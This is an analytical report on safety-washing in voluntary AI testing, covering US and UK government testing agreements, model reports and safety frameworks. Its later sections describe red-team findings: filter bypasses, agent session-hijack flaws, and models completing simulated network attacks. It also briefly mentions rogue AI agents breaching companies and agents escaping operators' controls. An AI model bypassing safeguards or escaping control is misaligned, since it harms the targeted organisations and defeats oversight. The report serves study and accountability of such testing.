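# Safety-washing and unearned reassurance in voluntary AI testing and published risk documents

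## What voluntary testing and risk documents are, and what safety-washing means

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, let government institutes and private evaluators test some of their models. They also publish documents about the dangers those models may pose and how the companies plan to deal with them. Much of this is voluntary. California and the European Union have begun to attach legal duties to some of the documents, but a company in the United States needs no federal licence to release a model. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for early government access to new models but does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Here, voluntary assurance means the things a company does, without a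 legal order, that give outsiders reason to think its systems are safe. Critics suspect that these reasons are often weak, and call this safety-washing.

A testing agreement is a voluntary arrangement under which a developer gives a government body access to its models, often before release. The UK AI Security Institute (the UK institute), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and a center in the US Commerce Department have led this work. The US center opened as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since October 2026. Government staff run the tests and write up the findings. In May 2026 NIST, the center's parent agency, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier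 AI National Security Testing*, and reported more than 40 evaluations to date. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the underlying model can do.

After a bad result, the developer decides what to do. NIST describes the hoped-for outcome as "voluntary product improvements", and it announced no pass or fail criterion, meaning a result named in advance that would stop or change a release. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) contrasts this with car safety, where federal researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national standards. Outsiders can check the AI testers' work only as far as the testers publish it. The US center has stopped publishing its research, and the UK institute publishes findings but doesn't say whether a model is safe.

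A model report, also called a system card or model card, is the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks. It is based mostly on the developer's own tests. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, much of the testing still takes place inside the companies. It combines automated question sets with red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get round a model's safeguards. Outside evaluators sometimes contribute. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), they usually work under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that developers might respond to bad results by disclosing the behaviour, postponing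 the release, or training the model to refuse certain requests. A model report normally comes out with the model, so the public reads it after the company has decided to release.

In a safety framework, a company names the levels of capability it considers dangerous, such as expert help with biological weapons or autonomous hacking, and sets out what it will do when a model reaches one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is an example. The company writes the policy, measures its own models against it and can later rewrite it. Freese (2026), in the short opinion piece *A Safety Promise Is Not a Safety Mechanism*, adds that the same company bears the cost of stopping, so the arrangement relies on it to hold back just when doing so becomes expensive. In December 2025, IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Not Safe?* reported on an assessment in which most companies' frameworks met between 8% and 35% of criteria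 that safety-critical industries have long used. Low scores are unsurprising for a young industry, but the lack of clearly defined risk thresholds is more damaging, because if a company has not stated what counts as too dangerous, outsiders cannot tell when it has crossed that threshold.

The last of these documents takes its form from older industries. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms in Britain write them, and a regulator can reject them. A safety case sketch is an outline of such an argument with some of the evidence missing or assumed. Both AI developers and outside researchers write sketches. No regulator has to receive or accept one, and a sketch can hardly have a bad result in the way a test can, since its main use is to show which evidence a full case would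 need. Sketches are useful for that purpose, but readers may mistake the outline for a finished argument.

### From greenwashing to safety-washing

The biologist Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" in 1986 to describe hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the environment's sake and saved on laundry as a result. The word spread quickly and was used loosely. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) rejects the dictionary definition of greenwash as "disinformation", because the typical complaint concerned true statements taken out of context. It settles on selective disclosure, which means publishing good results and withholding bad ones to create a misleadingly positive impression. In one of its examples, a cruise line advertised advanced wastewater treatment but had installed the equipment on only 3 of its 26 ships, the ones that sailed in Alaska, where the law was strictest. It also cites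 a survey by the marketing firm TerraChoice of environmental claims on 1,018 products in large American and Canadian shops. TerraChoice judged that all but one product made claims that were false or risked misleading buyers. The most common fault, found on 57% of the products, was advertising one green attribute without mentioning bigger problems.

Critics soon applied the suffix to other causes. In an early example close to the AI case, they accused companies that joined the United Nations' Global Compact, a voluntary scheme for responsible business, of "bluewashing", or repairing their image by association with the UN. Gaining public or official acceptance through association with a respected body or procedure is called legitimation. With AI it often takes the form of co-branding, where a developer uses a testing body's name in its public statements, or the testing body uses the developer's.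 Unlike a fake eco-label, the association may be genuine, but even when an institute did test the model, readers still have to work out what that shows.

The term "ethics-washing" came next. In the late 2010s technology companies published AI principles, hired ethicists and convened advisory boards, and critics suspected that the purpose was to hold off regulation. Google's AI ethics council, which the company dropped in 2019 after employees protested, became a standard example. One person in AI ethics recalled that people in the field were using "safety-washing" by 2018, in a comment under *Safetywashing*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong. The post was meant to give a handy name to something its author expected to grow, because as more money and attention flowed to AI safety, more people would have a motive to present ordinary AI development as safety work. Its example was a company that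 planned to train models to operate all the world's software interfaces and advertised this as the "safest path to general intelligence". On greenwashing, the author guesses that hotel towel signs probably do a little good and that some of the people who put them up sincerely care.

A year later, AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), an opinion piece that quotes Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, applied the word to governments at the Bletchley Park summit, where Britain launched its institute. It argued that world leaders had lent their legitimacy to the companies' idea of safety, which looks for safety inside the model, when harm arises from the way people and institutions use it. Part of this is a serious point from safety engineering, which distinguishes reliable software from safe software. But the piece also calls a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron.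 On that view, every test of such a model is safety-washing, whatever the testers do or publish, so the word can't help anyone tell good tests from bad ones.

Applying the idea of greenwashing to AI raises a further difficulty. An inspector can measure a power company's emissions and compare them with its brochure, but there is no agreed measure of how safe an advanced AI model is. Outsiders can still compare the confidence a company's statements produce with the evidence it has disclosed. Unearned reassurance is a rise in outsiders' confidence larger than the disclosed evidence justifies, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

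### Two meanings of safety-washing

In machine learning research, safety-washing has a narrower meaning. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use it for passing off gains in general capability as progress in safety. They asked whether scores on the benchmarks (standard scored tests) that researchers treat as measures of safety rise simply because models get more capable. To measure capability, they took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve general tests, in areas such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and scored each model on the single dimension along which the models differed most. That dimension accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then calculated how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

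Two popular tests of "alignment", meaning how well a model's answers suit what people want, correlated closely with capability. The correlation was 79% for MT-Bench, in which an AI judge grades conversations, and 62% for Chatbot Arena, in which users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The general tests correlated with one another at about 67% on average, and the researchers treat anything below 40% as low. A company could therefore train a bigger model, watch these scores rise and announce an advance in alignment without having done any safety work. Tests of which answers people prefer were always likely to reward capability, and an improvement that comes from capability can still be real, since a more capable model may give fewer wrong answers. But Ren and colleagues show that such a score is poor evidence of safety work beyond the ordinary growth in capability.

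The broader meaning, which suits testing agreements and risk documents better, is presenting an activity as evidence of safety when it does little to show or improve safety, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. The two meanings overlap, since a capability gain presented as safety progress will reassure people who can't tell the difference. But either can occur alone. A developer with excellent benchmarks could publish only the favorable results, and a developer with a benchmark that mainly measures capability could explain this honestly.

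### True sentences, false impression

Safety-washing can happen without anyone lying. Suppose a developer runs ten tests for dangerous capabilities. Two break down for technical reasons, and the team leaves them out. One gives an ambiguous result on hacking, which the security staff want to keep private for defensible reasons. Someone in communications then writes a summary of the seven clean results and mentions that a respected institute had access to the model. Every sentence in the summary is true and nobody set out to deceive, yet a reader will believe that the model passed everything and that the institute approved it. This is why *The Means and End of Greenwash* (Lyon and Montgomery, 2015) defines greenwash by its effect on the audience, as communication that leads people to form overly positive beliefs.

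The peanut scandal that AlgoSoc retells involved both misleading reporting and fraud. The Peanut Corporation of America held a certificate throughout. When it found salmonella in its products, its chief executive had staff retest until a sample came back clean. That result was real, but reporting it alone was enough to mislead a buyer. The company also committed fraud by reusing old negative results to cover new positive ones. Nine people died, and the executive went to prison.

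Selective disclosure can even make participation in a voluntary programme a sign of worse performance. From the mid-1990s, American electric utilities could report cuts in greenhouse gases to a voluntary government programme, and the rules let them report single successful projects without disclosing their total emissions. According to research that Lyon and Maxwell summarise, the utilities that took part between 1995 and 2003 reported reductions while their actual emissions rose, whereas those that stayed out cut their emissions.

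Readers of model reports usually cannot protect themselves by assuming the worst about whatever a company leaves out, because they do not know which tests the developer ran. In theory, if a firm can disclose verifiable facts at no cost, an audience that treats every omission as bad news will force it to disclose everything. But this argument fails when the audience does not know whether the firm has the missing information. Accusations can also discourage disclosure. In Lyon and Maxwell's model of greenwashing, pressure from activists deters the practice but also persuades some firms with good records to disclose nothing. Calling every imperfect model report safety-washing may similarly lead companies to publish fewer reports.

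### How much a statement is worth

Whether reassurance is earned depends on how much more probable the company's statement is if the system is safe than if it is not. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio. Suppose the announcement "outside testers found no serious problem" has a probability of 0.9 if the system is safe and 0.5 if it is not. The ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.5, or 1.8, so a reader who started at even odds should now put the odds of safety at 1.8 to 1, a probability of about 64%. If the announcement leaves her 90% sure, the extra confidence, roughly 26 percentage points, is unearned.

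The second number, how often the same reassuring sentence would appear about an unsafe system, matters most and is the hardest for outsiders to estimate. The number is high if the tests catch little. Alex Mallen of the research group Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to ensure that results reveal much beyond the settings in which evaluators test the model. The number is also high if the company would have published something reassuring whatever the testers found. A pass or fail criterion lowers it, because an unsafe system would sometimes fail and the sentence would then not appear. If the sentence is equally likely whether the system is safe or unsafe, it should not change anyone's view of the system's safety, however distinguished the testers.

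### Voluntary assurance against weak requirements

The practical dispute is over who should demand the evidence. On 10 November 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill that would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to their most powerful models before release. MeriTalk reported that the agency would normally have 30 days to review a model, and that developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes current practice by contrasting "institutional faith" with "verifiable evidence".

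Requiring companies to publish risk documents does not guarantee that the documents contain evidence, though. Brundage and colleagues, who want rigorous outside audits of AI companies, worry that auditing could become a checkbox exercise. A weak document that a regulator requires may mislead more than a weak voluntary one, because people assume that an official has read it closely, or it may mislead less, because the company cannot choose to publish nothing. Some evidence suggests that scrutiny helps even without a general legal duty to disclose. *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, which covers 4,750 public companies in 45 countries between 2004 and 2007, found that the more environmentally damaging firms disclosed less selectively, particularly in countries where they were more exposed to scrutiny and global norms.

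The first question is whether voluntary assurance makes outsiders more confident in AI systems than the evidence warrants. The second is whether it is better or worse in this respect than a weak document that the law requires. AI's record is too short to settle the second question, but other industries have tried both arrangements. The chemical industry ran a voluntary safety programme called Responsible Care, and the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft flew with a safety case that the rules required.

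## The US government's testing agreements with AI companies, 2024 to 2026

The American testing agreements began under President Biden and continued after the change of administration. They now cover the five largest American developers, but outsiders have not seen the agreements or most of the results.

### The memoranda of August 2024

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with the U.S. AI Safety Institute on 29 August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes a memorandum of understanding with each company, giving the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also work together on research into measuring dangerous capabilities and reducing risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety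 improvements.

Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, called the memoranda "non-legally binding agreements". Neither NIST nor the companies appear to have published the text, so outsiders don't know which models count as "major", how long before release the testers get them, whether a company can refuse a particular test, or who decides what is published afterwards. They also don't know whether the memoranda limit how a company may describe the testing in its announcements. Certification bodies usually control the use of their mark, because otherwise anyone who has dealt with them could imply approval.

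The memoranda still improved on the voluntary safety commitments that sixteen companies had already made to the Biden administration. FedScoop, a federal technology news site, noted that the new agreements went deeper because officials could review the models. Officials who test a model don't have to rely only on the company's word, and they may find something the company didn't know. The institute also published some of its early work. In late 2024, it and the UK institute issued joint reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

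### The renaming of June 2025

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* quotes his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The new name dropped the word "safety", but the center's main tasks stayed much the same: evaluating models, negotiating voluntary agreements and helping industry write voluntary standards. Lutnick also promised that the center would ensure commercial systems "remain secure to our national security standards", but did not explain what would count as failing them.

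The center's new mandate makes its findings harder to interpret. NIST calls the center "industry's primary point of contact" in the government in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which describes it under its current name. The center is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, contrasted this with the old institute's mission of advancing the science of AI safety together with universities and civil society, though she thought the institute had served those groups poorly too. This doesn't make the center's staff bad testers, but an outsider should give somewhat less weight to the center's good news about American models than to the same news from a body whose job doesn't include promoting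 American AI.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A day earlier, news broke that the White House was considering mandatory review of models before release, and Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* names Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, as the catalyst. The agreements cover evaluation before and after release and joint research, and they allow testing in classified environments. Officials from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which the center convenes.

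The center also renegotiated its older agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". According to NIST, the new terms reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, but the agency did not say which terms had changed. NIST's 2024 announcement emphasized safety research and feedback on "potential safety improvements", while its 2026 announcement emphasized "voluntary product improvements" and giving the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition. Going by the 2026 wording, the results are mainly for the government, and the public was never promised them.

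Transformer's July 2026 analysis, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, points out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to the center. Congress also has not given the center a permanent legal basis, so an administration can change its work at will, as the current one did in the months after May.

### More than 40 evaluations, about seven published

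NIST's figure of more than 40 completed evaluations includes tests of advanced models that companies had not released. The agency did not list the evaluations or explain what it counts as one, so a week of tests on a finished model and a quick check of an early version might each count.

The published results are far fewer. Besides the two joint reports of 2024, at least five assessments have appeared since the renaming, and all five have Chinese models as their subject:

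- In September 2025 the center compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST reported shortcomings in the DeepSeek models' security and said that they censored some responses.
- CAISI next examined Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI had released in November 2025. The center judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American ones.
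- Testing DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the frontier.
- The two most recent assessments, of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, appeared in July 2026.

That makes about seven publications for more than 40 evaluations, or roughly one in six. The share was lower when NIST gave its figure in May, because the two July assessments came later. The only two publications about American models date from 2024, under the previous administration.

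The assessments of Chinese models do contain some information about American models, which the center uses for comparison. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the center measured how far each model got towards a working attack on 41 real security holes in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 40.7% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 38.1%, against 21.4% for GLM-5.2. The developers' system-level safeguards on the American models were off for these tests, so the scores measure what the models can do rather than what an ordinary user could get from them.

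*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) takes a similar approach but does not name the American models. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. The most dangerous hacking tools in these tables are American.

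The tables provide much less evidence about whether the safeguards on the American models are good enough. The GLM-5.2 assessment includes tests of Opus models and GPT-5.5 with their public safeguards switched on, and these models answered fewer sensitive biology questions than GLM-5.2 did. But a buyer or a legislator needs to know whether the safeguards would stop a determined attacker, and a comparison with a weaker competitor can't show that. The pattern is consistent with selective disclosure, since the center has published comparisons that favor American developers and kept its assessments of their own products private. There is also a more innocent explanation. Anyone can download the Chinese models once their developers release the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), so the center needs no company's permission to test them and has no confidential access to protect.

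### The halt to publication

In June 2026 the administration told the center to stop publishing its assessments. The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report that relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to them, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross asked for a halt while the government carried out the executive order Trump signed on 2 June. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for security to play a larger part in evaluating models. Some other officials resented this because they thought the order gave a new group work the center was already doing. The White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross on the record and described a "whole-of-government effort", but neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

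The same unnamed sources said that the White House had told the center to take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer also reported that the Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website in May without explanation. The text is still available on a press-release service. In mid-November, the announcement was missing from the list of AI news on NIST's site. This is weak evidence of removal, because the list also lacked the GLM-5.2 assessment, which the center's own page still displayed.

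The halt did not last, at least for Chinese models. The GLM-5.2 assessment is dated 8 July but cites Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so the center must have finished it later than its stated date. The Kimi K3 assessment followed on 23 July. In October, the center, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued voluntary guidance on what developers should do when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escape their operators' controls, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes. The Associated Press's statement in November that the center had stopped publishing its research was too broad. But NIST's news list showed no model assessment after July, and members of Congress had been asking since August why the reports had stopped.

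The government has since added more testing, with even less public detail. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported that the tests concern hacking and that the announcement came weeks after rogue AI agents had breached several companies. According to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, the White House did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would begin. A company could therefore announce that it had taken part without readers knowing what was measured.

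### Leadership, money and the move towards the White House

The center has lost two directors since April 2026. The first, Collin Burns, had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the White House forced him out after four days. Tom's Hardware, citing the Washington Post, reports that officials worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration, even though he had given up his shares in the company to take the job. His successor, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements and then also left, which MeriTalk called the second leadership change in three months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

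The Associated Press puts the center's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer puts it at about $15 million this year because it includes half of a $10 million federal technology loan that the center is spreading over two years. Either amount is very little for testing the models of five large American companies and their Chinese competitors. Transformer nevertheless considers the center's technical staff among the strongest in Washington.

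In October, CNA relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Information's source, an unnamed White House official, blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. An unnamed Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to manage the center jointly. In November, the Associated Press, citing two unnamed former officials, reported that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Several anonymous people gave two news organisations roughly the same account, so some such shift probably happened, but no public document records the new arrangement.

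Critics told the Associated Press that the executive branch could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others argued that the center might gain prominence and money from being closer to the president. Both could happen. The government's handling of Mythos suggests that the people with power over releases work in the White House, so testers who are closer to them may have more influence on decisions. But the change also makes it harder for outsiders to tell why the center has published nothing about a model. The reason might be a confidentiality clause or a lack of staff, as before, or it might now be that a political adviser preferred not to publish.

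### How companies and officials describe the agreements

Officials have presented the agreements as good news from the start. NIST wrote in the subtitle of its 2024 announcement that they "will help advance safe and trustworthy AI innovation for all". Elizabeth Kelly, director of the US AI Safety Institute, called them "an important milestone as we work to help responsibly steward the future of AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "happy to have reached an agreement" on pre-release testing and thought it important that this happen "at the national level", according to SC Media.

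Officials and companies used similar language in 2026. Fall said that "independent, rigorous measurement science is essential to understanding frontier AI" and described the agreements as work "in the public interest". Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, linked testing to public trust most directly. In Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*, she described continual, careful testing as a condition for "building trust and confidence" in the most advanced systems. After the October guidance on runaway agents, NIST suggested that the practices in it could also strengthen public confidence.

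None of these people claimed that a particular model was safe or that the government had approved it. Crampton's claim is true, but she offered tests as a source of public trust when the public had no prospect of seeing the results. Both sides gain from this co-branding, because the companies can mention a government tester and the center can show that the leading companies cooperate with it. Headlines strengthen the impression of government approval. Fox Business wrote that the administration would "review" models "ahead of public release", which would suggest to most readers that a model could fail the review.

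### The defence of private testing

The best reason to value the agreements is that they have made products more secure. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the center's testers had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker could have used the flaws to take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI said it fixed both within one business day. The same month, Anthropic reported that American and British government testers had found ways around the filters it uses to block dangerous requests, and that it had rebuilt part of the system in response.

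These accounts come from the companies, which have more reason to publicise flaws they have fixed than flaws they have left open. Still, the accounts are specific, and the government testers could have contradicted them. The benefit they describe also does not depend on outsiders reading a report, since the fixes made ChatGPT Agent safer even for users who had never heard of the center.

Confidentiality probably helped to produce that benefit. A company is more willing to hand over an unreleased model with its safeguards removed if it trusts the testers not to publish what they find. Publishing a way around a filter before the developer has fixed it would help attackers, and classified testing lets specialists use knowledge about weapons that they could never put in a public report. If the government insisted on publishing everything, companies might stop volunteering, and officials would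 know less than they do now. OpenAI has asked the government to give the center more resources and responsibilities, which suggests that it wants more than automatic approval, although it might also prefer a cooperative tester to a regulator that could block its products.

This is a good defence of the testing and of keeping some details secret, but it does not justify keeping everything secret. The joint reports of 2024 show that testers can publish findings about American models, and the GLM-5.2 assessment includes hacking scores for Mythos Preview without any instructions for an attack. The center's official mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, which weakens the national security argument for at least part of its work. Companies may still have commercial reasons to keep unclassified results private.

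### What "tested by the US government" tells an outsider

In 2024, when only two companies had signed agreements, taking part in the US government's testing may have been a small sign of good faith. All five leading developers now take part, so a developer's announcement that the government tested its new model before release no longer separates careful companies from careless ones. The model's release also doesn't mean that it passed, since the government has not announced any result that would count as failing.

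The announcement could still be good news if testing leads developers to repair flaws. Suppose, hypothetically, that without government testing, 30% of new models would be released with a serious security flaw. If testers find half of these flaws and developers repair 80% of those found, the share of flawed models falls to 18%. An outsider who hears that a model went through this process can then raise her confidence that it has no such flaw from 70% to 82%. If testers find only 10% of the flaws and developers repair half of those, the share falls only to 28.5%, and her confidence should rise by just 1.5 percentage points. The announcement would read the same in either case. NIST has published the number of evaluations, but she can't work out from that number how often testers find flaws or how often developers fix them.

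She has some reason to suspect that the second case is closer to the truth for recent models. According to Transformer, OpenAI's model report for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that the US center found. The center may have found flaws that the companies could not mention because the testing was classified. But it has a small budget and no permanent director, so it may simply have found less.

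AI agents are hard to test, even for a well-funded body. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even when the task is booking a flight. Older methods check whether the agent booked the right flight and can miss a serious mistake it made in the process. The center's mandate also focuses on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Tests confined to those risks would provide little evidence about whether a model gives bad medical advice or discriminates against job applicants, though members of the public who hear "tested by the government" may well assume that the tests cover such things.

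Outsiders also can't infer the missing test results from the government's decisions. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that the center seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but that the findings had little influence. The outcome apparently depended on a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, so a model's availability may reflect who won that contest rather than what the tests found.

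Bills in Congress would change some of this. Transformer describes an AI Security and Innovation Act that would write the center's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, while a broader draft would authorise $100 million and have the center license private auditors. Even the broader draft would not force developers to follow the auditors' recommendations. A better-funded center would presumably find more flaws, but outsiders would need evidence of that to be reassured. NIST could supply some now, without helping attackers, by reporting how many of its 40 or more evaluations led a developer to change a model before release.

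## Testing by the UK institute, which publishes findings but gives no verdict

The UK institute kept publishing through the summer when the White House told the institute's American counterpart to stop. In 2026 it reported on tests of named models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of the findings embarrassed the developers, and one embarrassed the institute itself. The institute has declined since its founding to say whether a model is safe, so the findings don't include that judgment.

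The institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was published by its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It says the institute is not a regulator, takes no responsibility for release decisions and does not aim to designate any system as "safe". Three months later the AI Safety Institute (AISI) restated these limits in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), adding that it gives developers feedback "without any representations or warranties as to its accuracy". Its staff explained the limits in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), where they said they thought the science was "too nascent" for an outside test to certify a system.

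Yet in the same papers officials hoped testing would make people more confident. The ministry expected the institute to "pave the way for increased adoption of advanced AI" by improving safety. According to the 2024 approach paper, the leading companies share the objective of "supporting public trust in AI safety". *Early lessons* lists public confidence among the benefits of independent testing, since a tester without a conflict of interest can check what companies claim. These hopes are compatible with the disclaimers, because a tester can earn confidence by finding faults that developers then repair. But if the institute's involvement reassures people even though it never calls anything safe, readers are supplying the verdict themselves, and honest testing of a worrying model ought to lower their confidence.

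### The promise made at Bletchley

The companies' side of the arrangement dates from the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, and no signed text of it appears to be public. Descriptions of it differ in strength. The 2024 approach paper says that countries and companies "recognised the importance of collaborating" on tests of the next generation of models. In a progress report that May, AISI wrote that 11 countries and the leading developers had "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations". The strongest description is in *Safety first?* (2024) by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how AI affects society. It says that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic committed to giving the UK institute access to their latest models before release.

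The wording matters because, as the Ada Lovelace Institute noted from press reports, three of the four major developers had by then failed to give the UK institute the access it requested. They broke a promise under the strongest version of the wording but not under the weakest, since a company can recognise the importance of collaborating and still decline to hand over a model. The same vagueness affected the later dispute about Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

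Access has since improved, at least from two companies. The institute tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in 2024 and again in 2026, and it signed research partnerships with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and Microsoft in May 2026. But judging by the titles and summaries in its list of posts, by late October 2026 it had devoted no post to a test of a Google or Microsoft model. Outsiders can't tell whether it tested those companies' models and kept the results private or didn't test them.

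### How a test runs

The institute lacks the capacity to test every model. At first it chose models by estimating how likely each was to have harmful abilities, based on the computing power used in training and how widely available the model would be. By October 2024 it was concentrating on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones.

Before a model arrives, the institute's staff design and approve the experiments and write a draft report, including the kinds of headline statement they expect to make. They call this preregistration. It saves time when a release is imminent and makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis once the results are in. Outsiders gain less from it because they can't compare the published findings with the plan. The institute keeps the details of its methods confidential, which is a reasonable way to stop anyone from manipulating the tests but prevents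 that comparison.

To find out what a model can do at its worst, the testers want a version that its developer has not trained to refuse, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and regular conversations with the company's engineers. *Early lessons* describes three tiers of testing:

- Light testing is automated and takes a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting.
- Standard testing adds manual work such as devising new attacks, and takes one to two weeks. Staff move to it when the automated results suggest a worrying jump over earlier models.
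- Elevated testing can take several weeks. It brings in full expert red-teaming and sometimes trials that measure how much a model helps people with a task.

The institute called this an ideal it was still working towards. The main weakness, which its staff also named, is that a light test may miss a danger and so never trigger the deeper tests. How often this happens was an open question.

The testers report to the developer, ideally before release. In 2024 they hoped to agree in advance on thresholds that would oblige the developer to act, but the findings the institute published in 2026 included no such threshold.

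The institute publishes "a select portion" of its results and holds back proprietary, sensitive or national security information. The proprietary exception could cover a good deal, since developers have an interest in calling things proprietary. The institute has not explained in either methods paper whether a company sees a draft before publication, may ask for changes, or can insist on them. Companies clearly learn of some findings early, because in August OpenAI published its own account of an incident on the same day as the institute. Security researchers routinely and legitimately warn a company before going public, but outsiders would still read a report differently if they knew the company had edited it.

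### Tests of hacking ability

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the institute published its results that month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The main test was the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that the institute later used to test Kimi K3. Testers gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not finish a second simulation, which imitates an industrial control system.

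The institute published the test's limits alongside its results. The simulated network had no active defenders and few of the defensive tools that real networks often have, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers therefore could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended organisation.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), published in May, reports that a newer version of the same model finished the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts is a small sample. If the nine successes across both versions' twenty attempts had fallen at random, a gap at least this wide would appear about 37% of the time. But the new version was also the first model to solve the industrial simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts, so it probably was better. The institute warned against treating any single benchmark as a precise measure.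 It also observed that a new version of an existing model can matter as much as a new release, so a published test result can go out of date within weeks even though the model's name stays the same.

By December the institute had built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

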